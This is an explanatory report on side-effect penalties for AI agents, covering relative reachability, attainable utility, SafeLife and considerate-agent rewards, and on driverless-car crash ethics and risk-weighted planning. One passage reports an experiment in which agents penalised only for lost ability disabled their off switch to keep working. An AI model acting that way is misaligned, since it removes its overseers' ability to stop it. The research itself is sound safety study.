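| Starting state | **50** | 35 |
| Machine never acted | 33 | **48** |
| Machine skipped this step | 50 | 50 |
| Machine skipped this step, with look-ahead | **49** | 48 |

In the actual experiments, which used more elaborate measures, most penalties with the never-acted baseline led agents to put the vase back, but none with the other two baselines did.

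The stepwise baseline has its own problems in traffic. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing for a moment, so the penalty would not count any coffee it spills, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Worse, if the courier is speeding towards a pedestrian and would hit her by doing nothing, it gets no penalty for hitting her. A default such as "follow the road and brake for people" would fix this, but somebody would have to write one for each kind of machine.

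In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found another flaw in the stepwise penalty with look-ahead. Suppose an agent has to open its front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so shutting the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The researchers therefore went back to comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent had never acted.

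But using the world as it would have been without the agent as the baseline also made an agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. Shutting the door and putting the vase back both return the world to that baseline. People want the door shut but don't want the vase put back, because they wanted the vase saved, and no choice of baseline includes that preference.

### Measuring the difference

An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This fails when the task requires anything irreversible. Suppose a box blocks an agent's way to the goal in a grid world. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position. It receives the full penalty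 for both options, so it takes the shorter path.

Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, asks how many states the machine has put out of reach. Let $\rho(s;x)$ be the reachability of state $x$ from state $s$. If time doesn't matter, this is the probability of getting from $s$ to $x$ at all under the best policy; otherwise a discount makes distant states count as less reachable. Then

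$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\{0,\;\rho(s';x)-\rho(s;x)\},$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states and $|\mathcal S|$ is their number. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so the agent pushes it to the right. In the experiments, relative reachability achieved near-optimal results on the box with all three baselines, while the simpler measure failed with all three. Only relative reachability and a related measure, attainable utility, did well on the sushi, the vase and the box together, and they did so most reliably with the stepwise baseline.

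The formula assigns a hundred broken vases only about twice the deviation of one. Suppose a room contains only vases, each either whole or broken, and time is ignored. Breaking one vase rules out every state in which it is whole, which is half of them, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking two rules out three quarters, and breaking $k$ gives $1-2^{-k}$. The tenth vase adds less than 0.001, so a robot that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare the next.

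Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designer gives the machine some auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with its task, and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the penalised reward as

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|K_i(s,a)-K_i(s,\text{wait})\bigr|.$$

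Here $n$ is the number of auxiliary functions, and "wait" means doing nothing for one step. $K_i(s,a)$ is the highest discounted reward the machine could expect under auxiliary function $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that function from then on. $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$.

The vertical bars make the penalty count gains in ability as much as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested this choice on agents that could disable their off switch to keep working. With the never-acted baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful changes.

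### The SafeLife tests

Early tests of attainable utility preservation used grid worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, presented a harder test in a set of games based on the Game of Life. In this simulation, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns that do not affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

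Turner and colleagues trained agents on four of these tasks with a single auxiliary function, which a neural network generated from the agent's random exploration. They did not specify in the penalty that green cells mattered.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
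| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Another agent was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting condition. On two of the still tasks, it disturbed fewer green cells than the agent using attainable utility preservation but earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, it usually earned nothing and wandered about, as one would expect when the penalty compares a changing world with its starting state.

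These are good results for such a crude signal. Turner and colleagues were surprised that one arbitrary goal was enough, and suggest that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve. However, the agents were playing levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different training levels. When the experimenters set $\lambda$ high enough, the agent stopped moving. SafeLife also contains no people, and its score treats any disturbance of a green pattern as bad. The tests therefore show that an impact penalty can reduce change in a complicated world, but they can't show that it reduces harm. A follow-up, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent meant to transfer between tasks.

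### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method starts from a reason why side effects matter: someone may later want the machine to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks the vase today cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. The machine therefore receives a bonus for how well it could carry out an unknown future task:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s).$$

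$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$. Each task is to reach a particular goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. $V_i^*(s)$ is close to 1 if the agent could reach that state quickly from $s$ and 0 if it could never reach it. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and a small constant before that. In the tests, $\beta$ was the highest value that still let the agent do its job.

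By itself, this bonus makes the machine take the customer's sushi, because eaten sushi can't be used for future tasks. To prevent that, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that did nothing during the current task. The machine gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the idle agent could also have done it. If every action has a predictable result, $V_i^*(s)$ becomes the smaller of the two agents' values, and they prove that the bonus alone then never gives the machine a reason to depart from the default.

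The table compares the method with a bonus for being able to return to the starting state, giving the average number of sushi interferences or side effects per episode. The last two columns cover a task in which the agent collects coins among crates that it can jam against a wall.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two crates | Three crates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
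| Able to return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no idle agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Future tasks, idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Future tasks, idle agent, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Coins vanish when the agent collects them, so an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start loses its bonus at the first coin and has no further reason to be careful. The future-task agent still has a reason to protect the crates. The exact method performed perfectly wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory with three crates. The approximate version, learned by a neural network, left about one crate stuck per episode. None of these tests included a rescue that the agent might undo, so they don't show whether the method would put a rescued vase back on a belt.

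### Impact penalties since 2025

Recent work has used these ideas as parts of larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a theoretical framework, with proofs, that gives a machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority. One of them is a low-impact term based on attainable utility preservation, which ranks above the task.

Attainable utility preservation is hard to apply to a language model agent because it requires calculating the best the agent could do on each auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced those calculations with scores from small language models that assess each action for honesty, fairness and similar concerns. In one text-based game, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. Because the scores reflect judgments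 of right and wrong, the penalty no longer measures only change.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language model agents by testing finished agents. Others have built guards that check each action as the agent runs, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. That guard might have stopped the false murder tip in Philadelphia without a rule about police forms, since nobody can unsend a message to the police. The same is true of an ordinary email, so someone has to decide which exceptions a useful guard should make.

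### Asking who is affected

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus all measure what the machine could still do. Suppose the courier parks across a wheelchair ramp for twenty minutes, and a woman in a wheelchair misses her appointment. The courier can drive away at any time, so it has lost none of its own options and incurs little or no penalty.

*Be Considerate* (2021) makes this criticism and gives the machine a stake in other people's prospects instead. When the machine finishes its task in state $s'$, its reward for the last step is

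$$\alpha_1 R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s').$$

Each $V$ is a guess about how well things could go for others from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight the machine gives to its own task and to other people's prospects, respectively, so a machine with $\alpha_2=0$ ignores everyone else.

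To guard against rare disasters, a designer can replace the sum with the worst of the possible values. Another option is to use the prospects of whoever would be worst off. Another version counts losses from the starting state but gives no credit for gains, so the machine has no reason to abandon its deliveries and do good works. *Be Considerate* acknowledges that the machine may still harm people and then do just enough good to make up for it. A version for people who act at the same time as the machine gives it a reason to return a shared tool as soon as it has finished, and the same formula would give the courier a reason to keep off the ramp.

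The designer must supply the guesses about what other people want, but this is still less work than listing harms. For example, the guess that residents want to get into their building covers an entrance blocked by a parked van, a dropped parcel or a jammed door, so the designer doesn't have to list each one.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a machine that guesses how a situation affects whoever is nearby by imagining that the two have changed places. It values the swapped situation by its own standards, then averages that with its ordinary self-interested value, using weights fixed by a "selfishness" setting. The test used a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat, where either could injure the other in a collision. The robot earned a point for each step it survived. More selfish robots injured the cat more often, which also removed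 the only danger in the room. Less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting it.

The method works for the cat because a collision is bad for both the robot and the cat. It would not stop a driverless car from speeding through a puddle and soaking pedestrians, because a waterproof car that simulated being in their place would register no harm from getting wet. Bussmann and colleagues limit their assumption to some kinds of harm, such as physical damage. The simulated robot also had to know where the cat was, even when the cat was out of sight.

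Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's survey of negative side effects also covers methods in which people approve or correct what the machine does, and it learns from their feedback what to avoid. Feedback can reveal that residents hate the courier's horn but don't mind its tyre marks, which no measure of change would show. It has two weaknesses as protection for bystanders. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that a machine will learn to avoid side effects in general unless people supervise it in varied enough settings, and the people who give feedback are usually the machine's users, who may not object to a stranger's wet coat. Turner and colleagues mention that the state of a place can give some evidence of what strangers want without anyone asking them. If a room still has unbroken vases in it, the people who live there have presumably been walking round them.

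A penalty for harming absent people can also work on language model agents, though it makes them somewhat less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) penalised agents for doing each other favours that damaged an absent team's work. The penalty cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1% and the share of tasks with any favour from 77.5% to 70.5%.

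### Impact is not harm

A courier that delivers blood in time changes a patient's whole future, as everyone wants it to. A software agent that deletes one line about a penicillin allergy from a medical record changes almost nothing, but the next prescription may kill the patient. Any penalty based only on the size of a change seems bound to misjudge both cases.

A planner that looked far enough ahead would count the patient's death as a large change, but the formulas would still give it little weight. In the room of vases, relative reachability gave one broken vase a deviation of 0.5, and the deviation can never exceed 1. The penalty for a step that kills someone can therefore be at most twice the penalty for a step that breaks a vase. If $\beta$ is low enough for a robot to break the vase for 10 points, the same robot will accept any side effect for a little over 20 points.

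Krakovna and colleagues recognize that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. With suitable weights, a death could count as much as a million broken vases. The penalty would then come close to measuring harm, but only because people had told the machine what to value, and it would be least reliable for harms nobody had thought to mention.

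Turner and colleagues offer a better defence that doesn't equate change with harm. They suppose that there is a true objective covering everything the designers care about, such as not injuring factory workers, but that nobody can write it down in full. A machine that keeps this objective achievable may waste time or miss opportunities. The designers can correct those problems once they notice them, but they can't undo the destruction of something they needed. On this view, the penalty gives the designers time to correct a badly specified goal, which makes it reasonable to block some welcome changes.

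This argument is persuasive when waiting does little harm, as when an agent asks before deleting anything from a medical record. It is much less persuasive when the courier is carrying the blood, because delay then destroys something too, and a penalty that treats inaction as the safe default does not count that loss.

The defence also barely addresses harms that don't permanently limit what people can do. A soaked pedestrian is dry by the evening, a broken leg heals in three months, and a customer whom an agent has pressured with guilt-laden messages can still do everything she could before. The designers can correct the machine afterwards, but the person with the broken leg has still spent three months recovering.

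Krakovna and colleagues claim only that their method provides some necessary ingredients of a solution, and Bussmann and colleagues expect methods that consider other agents to complement impact penalties. Combining the two makes sense for the courier. A penalty on lasting change gives it a reason to shut a gate even when it doesn't know who lives behind it, and a term for other people's prospects gives it a reason to keep off the ramp. It would still need an explicit weight or limit on injuries, since a general aversion to change does not treat injuring a pedestrian as worse than damaging a gatepost.

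## Driverless cars: crash dilemmas, everyday risk and safe stopping

Somebody has to choose how much weight a driverless car gives to injuries, or what limit it puts on them. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar asked who should make that choice, using a case he called the tunnel problem. You are riding in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before the car enters a narrow tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips, blocking the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

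Millar thinks no single answer is right for everyone, so a designer could only pick one arbitrarily. For the person in the car, it is an end-of-life decision, and in medicine such decisions normally belong to the patient, so doctors may not force chemotherapy on someone who refuses it. By the same reasoning, a very old passenger should be free to choose in advance to die rather than hit a child, and others should be free to choose not to swerve. Millar accepts that designers can't ask passengers about every possible crash and thinks they should ask only when the stakes are high enough.

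The comparison with medicine supports letting the old passenger sacrifice herself, but not the child. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let a patient refuse resuscitation, because the life she gives up is her own. It doesn't give the passenger authority to tell the car not to swerve, since that would sacrifice a bystander who has had no say.

### What people say they want

Most passengers would probably use that authority to protect themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of US residents for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, as in the tunnel case.

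In the third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, such as a family member. They rated how likely they were to buy a car that would protect its passengers at all costs, and one that would minimise casualties even if that meant killing them both. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for the protective car and 19 for the casualty-minimising car, although participants still tended to call the sacrifice moral. In the fourth survey, they divided 100 points among several algorithms. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as one to buy.

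A law could require every car to minimise casualties, but participants were mostly against that too. In the last survey, their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. This is a lot to infer from what people said in 2015 about cars they had never ridden in, and the researchers warn that attitudes may change. Robotaxi passengers also don't buy the car, so the operator decides how to weigh their safety against other people's. The surveys are better evidence against Millar's proposal, because they suggest people want others to accept risks they would avoid themselves.

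Researchers launched the Moral Machine website in 2016 to ask similar questions on a far larger scale. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a car could not avoid killing one of two groups, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The dilemmas varied in nine respects, including the number and ages of the potential victims, whether they were people or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The combinations were largely random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each factor separately.

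*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions about driverless-car crash dilemmas from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants chose to spare the younger group about three times in four, making its chance of being spared 49 percentage points higher than the older group's. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

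The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster formed by much of East Asia and several Islamic countries. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

Visitors to the Moral Machine site chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations. The site also told them exactly who would die and how old each person was, which no car could know. A larger and more representative sample would not answer Heather Roff's objection in *The folly of trolleys* (2018) that such experiments establish what people think, which may differ from what morality requires. For example, visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues agree that public opinion should not have the final word, but they argue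 that designers need to know it because people who reject a car's rules may refuse to ride in it or share the road with it. This is a good reason for a government to explain an unpopular rule, but it does not justify programming cars to value homeless people less.

### The German rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a government panel chaired by a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules in 2017. Rule 8 states that a genuine choice between one human life and another depends too much on the actual situation for anyone to program an answer that is beyond ethical dispute. A court can excuse a driver who killed one person to save several, but only afterwards, in light of the circumstances. The commission doubted that a programmer could turn such judgments into a general instruction in advance.

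Rule 9 covers crashes that a car cannot avoid:

- The car must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

The first part conflicts directly with the Moral Machine's preference for the young. The second and third seem to conflict with each other, since a program that reduces injuries may do so by letting a smaller group suffer. The commission explains that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. If a program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which may injure a few people who can't be identified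 in advance. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member contrasts it with shooting down a hijacked airliner, where the people on board are already identifiable. Germany's constitutional court has forbidden such shootdowns.

The commission refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. Its members could not agree on the case in which all of them are already in imminent danger, so it left that case open. Under the commission's commentary on rule 9, a manufacturer may program a car to brake in whatever way injures the fewest people on average, but not to steer into an uninvolved pedestrian on the pavement to save five people on the road. This is stricter than the reading by Awad and colleagues, who take rule 9 to leave open whether a car may sacrifice the few for the many.

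Francis and Karhu also appealed to everyone's interests before anyone knows who will suffer, in their argument about the medical robot. The commission adds that the program must reduce everyone's risk equally, which few programs could do. A car that minimises the number of victims will tend to steer away from groups, so it protects people at bus stops more than people walking alone. Its program might still lower the risk to both, but someone walking alone could reasonably prefer a different program.

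The last part of rule 9 does not settle the tunnel problem either. The passenger helped create the risk by travelling in a car, so she must not sacrifice someone uninvolved, which the child arguably is. Hitting the child therefore seems to violate the rule. But the commission also says that nobody may impose on a car's user a duty to give up her own life, and swerving into the wall seems to violate that principle.

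### Whether trolley cases help

Several philosophers think the tunnel problem and the trolley cases it resembles are poor guides to driverless cars. In 2016 Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. A bystander at a trolley switch knows who will die, whereas a car can only estimate how likely each outcome is. Trolley cases also leave out who caused the danger and whether the manufacturer owes its passengers special protection.

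*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* objects, more practically, that a real car would do best to make an emergency stop in every such case. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, suspects that the cases make incompatible assumptions, namely that the crash is unavoidable and that the car still has enough control to choose its victim. At low speed the car may have that control, but hitting the wall would only injure the passenger. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car may be unable to steer around the child in time.

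Simple physics helps test both objections. Suppose the tyres can change the car's velocity by at most 8 metres per second every second, whether by braking or by turning. Suppose also that the car reacts instantly and has to move 2 metres sideways to miss the child.

| Speed | Distance to the child | If the car brakes | If the car swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 10 m | Hits the child at 21 km/h | Hits the wall at about 50 km/h |
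| 100 km/h | 10 m | Hits the child at 89 km/h | Cannot miss the child |
| 100 km/h | 20 m | Hits the child at 77 km/h | Hits the wall at about 100 km/h |

In the first case, braking is clearly better, because it removes 83% of the car's kinetic energy before the impact and does not send the passenger into a wall. The second case fits Himmelreich's suspicion, since the car is going too fast for a choice to be possible. But in the third, either course could easily kill someone, so the dilemma is physically possible. Himmelreich claims only that the assumptions may be inconsistent, and admits that the answer depends on empirical questions.

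The third case arises because the car approached a tunnel at 100 km/h on a road where a child could appear 20 metres ahead. At 50 km/h it would have stopped in about 12 metres. The planner's most important decision was therefore the speed it set before the child was in view.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases would be useful even if no car ever met one. The ideal gas law helps physicists understand real gases, although no real gas is ideal. Similarly, an imaginary crash can test a claim about what matters morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, the motorcyclist will kill several people. If it accelerates into him, he will die but they will live. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted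 to brake, so it must also matter whether the car does harm or allows it.

Keeling also replies to Nyholm and Smids that trolley cases help to determine how much value a planner should give each outcome, and that the probabilities come in afterwards. This is a good defence of using the cases to decide what a planner should count, but cases whose outcomes are certain cannot show how much risk of hitting a pedestrian an absolute prohibition should allow.

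Roff's criticism is about how a car would learn the answer. She expects driverless cars to use partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the machine cannot observe the whole state of the world. A parked van may hide a child, so the planner assigns a probability to each possibility, updates it with new observations, and chooses a series of actions. A car that learns by reinforcement needs many attempts and a reward for success. Roff mentions a drone at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to navigate by crashing more than 11,500 times. Engineers could simulate fatal dilemmas instead, but they would first have to decide which outcome to reward.

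Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that even someone who would divert the trolley should not let a car swerve if that puts others at risk. The argument relies partly on how moral and legal responsibility is divided among those involved. Such a rule is much easier to program than a comparison of victims. But it doesn't determine how fast the car should approach the tunnel, and it is of little use when ordinary driving already puts someone at risk whichever way the car moves.

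### How ordinary driving divides risk

A car that passes between a school bus and a cyclist has to choose a position in its lane. Moving left makes a collision with the bus more likely, and moving right endangers the cyclist, who has much less protection. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, gives this example in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018). He also describes a navigation app that sends drivers down a residential street to save time, although children may be playing there. The courier faces the same kind of choice between routes A and C.

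A human driver usually makes such choices without noticing. Each choice has a tiny effect, but the effects add up over a fleet's many trips. Himmelreich recommends studying crossings and turns at junctions partly because cars encounter them so often.

Planners that account for risk may not consider the risk to everyone. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes risk-based driving as a trade-off between progress and potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. It proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from its own perspective and from the perspectives of other road users. On the road with the school bus, a planner concerned only with its own passengers would move towards the cyclist, because a bicycle can harm them less than a bus can.

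### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that estimates how much risk each manoeuvre poses to each person. It repeats the following steps as it drives:

1. It generates many possible trajectories, which are short paths with a speed at each point, and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user.
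2. It sorts the trajectories into validity levels and keeps those at the highest level available. A trajectory that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level.
3. It scores the remaining trajectories for risk, comfort and progress. If none is fully valid, it scores them only for risk.
4. It follows the best one for a single time step, then plans again.

The maximum acceptable risk is therefore a cap that gives way when the car has no better option.

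Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, $R=pH$. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, which gives $p$. Severity, $H$, runs from 0 for a collision that hurts nobody to 1 for the worst possible injury. Geisslinger and colleagues based it on the probability of serious injury in US crash records. It depends on the part of the vehicle that takes the impact, on whether the person has a vehicle around them, and on how abruptly the collision changes their velocity:

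$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}} .$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses of the two parties and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, her velocity changes by 94% of the relative speed and the car's by 6%. By design, the model excludes age, gender and property damage.

$p$ and $H$ change along each trajectory. The planner uses the highest value of their product, so driving beside a cyclist for ten seconds can count the same as passing her in one second.

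The risk part of the score combines four terms, where lower is better:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R .$$

- $J_B$ represents total risk. It is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users.
- $J_E$ represents equality. It is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- $J_M$ represents the worst-off. It is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power $\gamma\ge1$ to reduce its influence.
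- $J_R$ represents responsibility. It adds up each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility for it, $r_i$, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Subtracting it makes the planner give less weight to people who created the danger.

The weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ determine how much each principle matters.

### Passing a cyclist beside a lorry

Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger catches up with a cyclist as a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. The taxi can pass close to the cyclist, pass close to the lorry, or wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. If it passes close to the cyclist, suppose the chance of hitting her is 60 in a million and the severity is 0.5, which makes her risk 30 in a million. The other figures are also invented, and all except those in the bottom row are in millionths.

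| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the lorry | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Passenger's risk | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| Lorry driver's risk | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total-risk term | 11.5 | 12.3 | 1 |
| Equality term | 19.7 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

If the taxi has to pass immediately, a planner that considers only its passenger will pass close to the cyclist. The total-risk term also slightly favours this. The equality term favours moving closer to the lorry, and the taxi does so if that term has the same weight as total risk. Expected harm then rises by about 7%, but the cyclist no longer bears most of it.

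The term for the worst-off does not distinguish between the two ways of passing, because a collision with the lorry is possible in both and the term does not reflect how likely it is. The collision is six times as likely in one of them. The term's raw value is also tens of thousands of times larger than the average risk, so with similar weights and a small $\gamma$ it would far outweigh the other terms.

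Waiting carries the least risk on every measure but delays the taxi by a few seconds. Unless a cap on risk rules out passing, whether the taxi waits depends on how much weight somebody has given to progress. A cap of 20 in a million for each person rules out both ways of passing, so the taxi has to wait. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their own cap with a car that stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would be too risky.

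When only two people are involved, the equality term can improve the car's score for raising the safer person's risk, even if the other person is no safer. Suppose a pedestrian's risk is 10 and the passenger's is 2. The total-risk term is 6 and the equality term is 8, for a score of 14. If the car raises the passenger's risk to 3 without helping the pedestrian, the terms become 6.5 and 7, and the score improves to 13.5. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Weighting total risk more than twice as heavily as equality would prevent it here, but Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests.

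The responsibility term also needs care, because the paper divides total risk by the number of road users but not the responsibility discount. With three road users, the total-risk term counts one third of a pedestrian's risk. If she is half responsible, the discount subtracts half of her risk, so the two terms together reward the car for endangering her. The paper says that giving both terms the same weight, $w_B$, prevents this, which would be true if both were divided by the number of road users.

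Even with the formula corrected, a car has little evidence about responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker. The child in the tunnel has broken a traffic rule but is too young to blame. The researchers also assign some responsibility to drivers of motor vehicles, however well they behave, because heavy, fast vehicles bring most of the danger to the road. That rule is easier to defend, since a car can estimate mass and speed much better than blame.

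### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the "standard" planner ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero under all three planners, the researchers compared the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users.

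Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put other road users at much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. These two groups still faced higher risks than people in vehicles, because any collision hurts them more.

In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the difference between predicted risk and actual harm partly to the small number of crashes and partly to inaccuracies in their model. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the tests. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a planner can shift predicted risk away from vulnerable people with little added risk to its passenger,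 but weaker evidence that fewer vulnerable people would get hurt.

The researchers leave society to set the weights and the cap, and call user choice an important requirement. Letting passengers choose their own weights would raise the same problem as Millar's proposal, because a passenger in a hurry could accept more danger to a cyclist. A regulator could instead fix the limits that protect people outside the car and let passengers choose only among settings within those limits.

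### Stopping is also a choice of means

Under Rule 19 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a vehicle in an emergency must enter a "safe condition" without human help, and countries should agree on what that means. Engineers call this the minimal risk condition, and this report calls it a safe stop.

An instruction to "stop safely", like a destination address, leaves open how the car should carry it out, and different ways of stopping endanger different people. A car with a failing sensor could stop in its lane, where a motorcyclist might run into it or an ambulance might get stuck behind it. It could pull over, which may mean crossing a cycle lane it can no longer sense properly, or it could drive on slowly to a lay-by.

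On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco seriously injured a pedestrian while pulling over to make a safe stop. A car with a human driver had hit the woman as she crossed a street and thrown her into the path of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour.

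Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to their reports, published in January 2024, the taxi moved again because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was supposed to clear the lane after that kind of collision. One camera captured the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track her as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

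The woman's injuries from the dragging were an unusually clear case of collateral harm, because the taxi had abandoned its journey and was pulling over to make the road safer for other people. Pulling over is often right after a minor scrape, since a car left in a busy lane can cause another crash. The mistake was pulling over without ruling out that somebody was under the car.

Suppose a blocked lane does 1 unit of harm on average and dragging a person does 10,000. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer detect her has too little information to put the chance that low. It should stay where it is even if its software rates a side impact as a much more likely explanation.

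In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after such collisions. It told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would find a fault that rare through driving alone. An engineer could look for it by simulating a person in every position around a stopped car and checking in which positions the software would make the car drive over them.

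### When stationary cars get in the way

A rule to stay put whenever in doubt would have prevented the dragging, but a stationary car can still harm people elsewhere, for example by delaying firefighters on their way to a burning building. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars interfered with its crews, some by stopping in their way.

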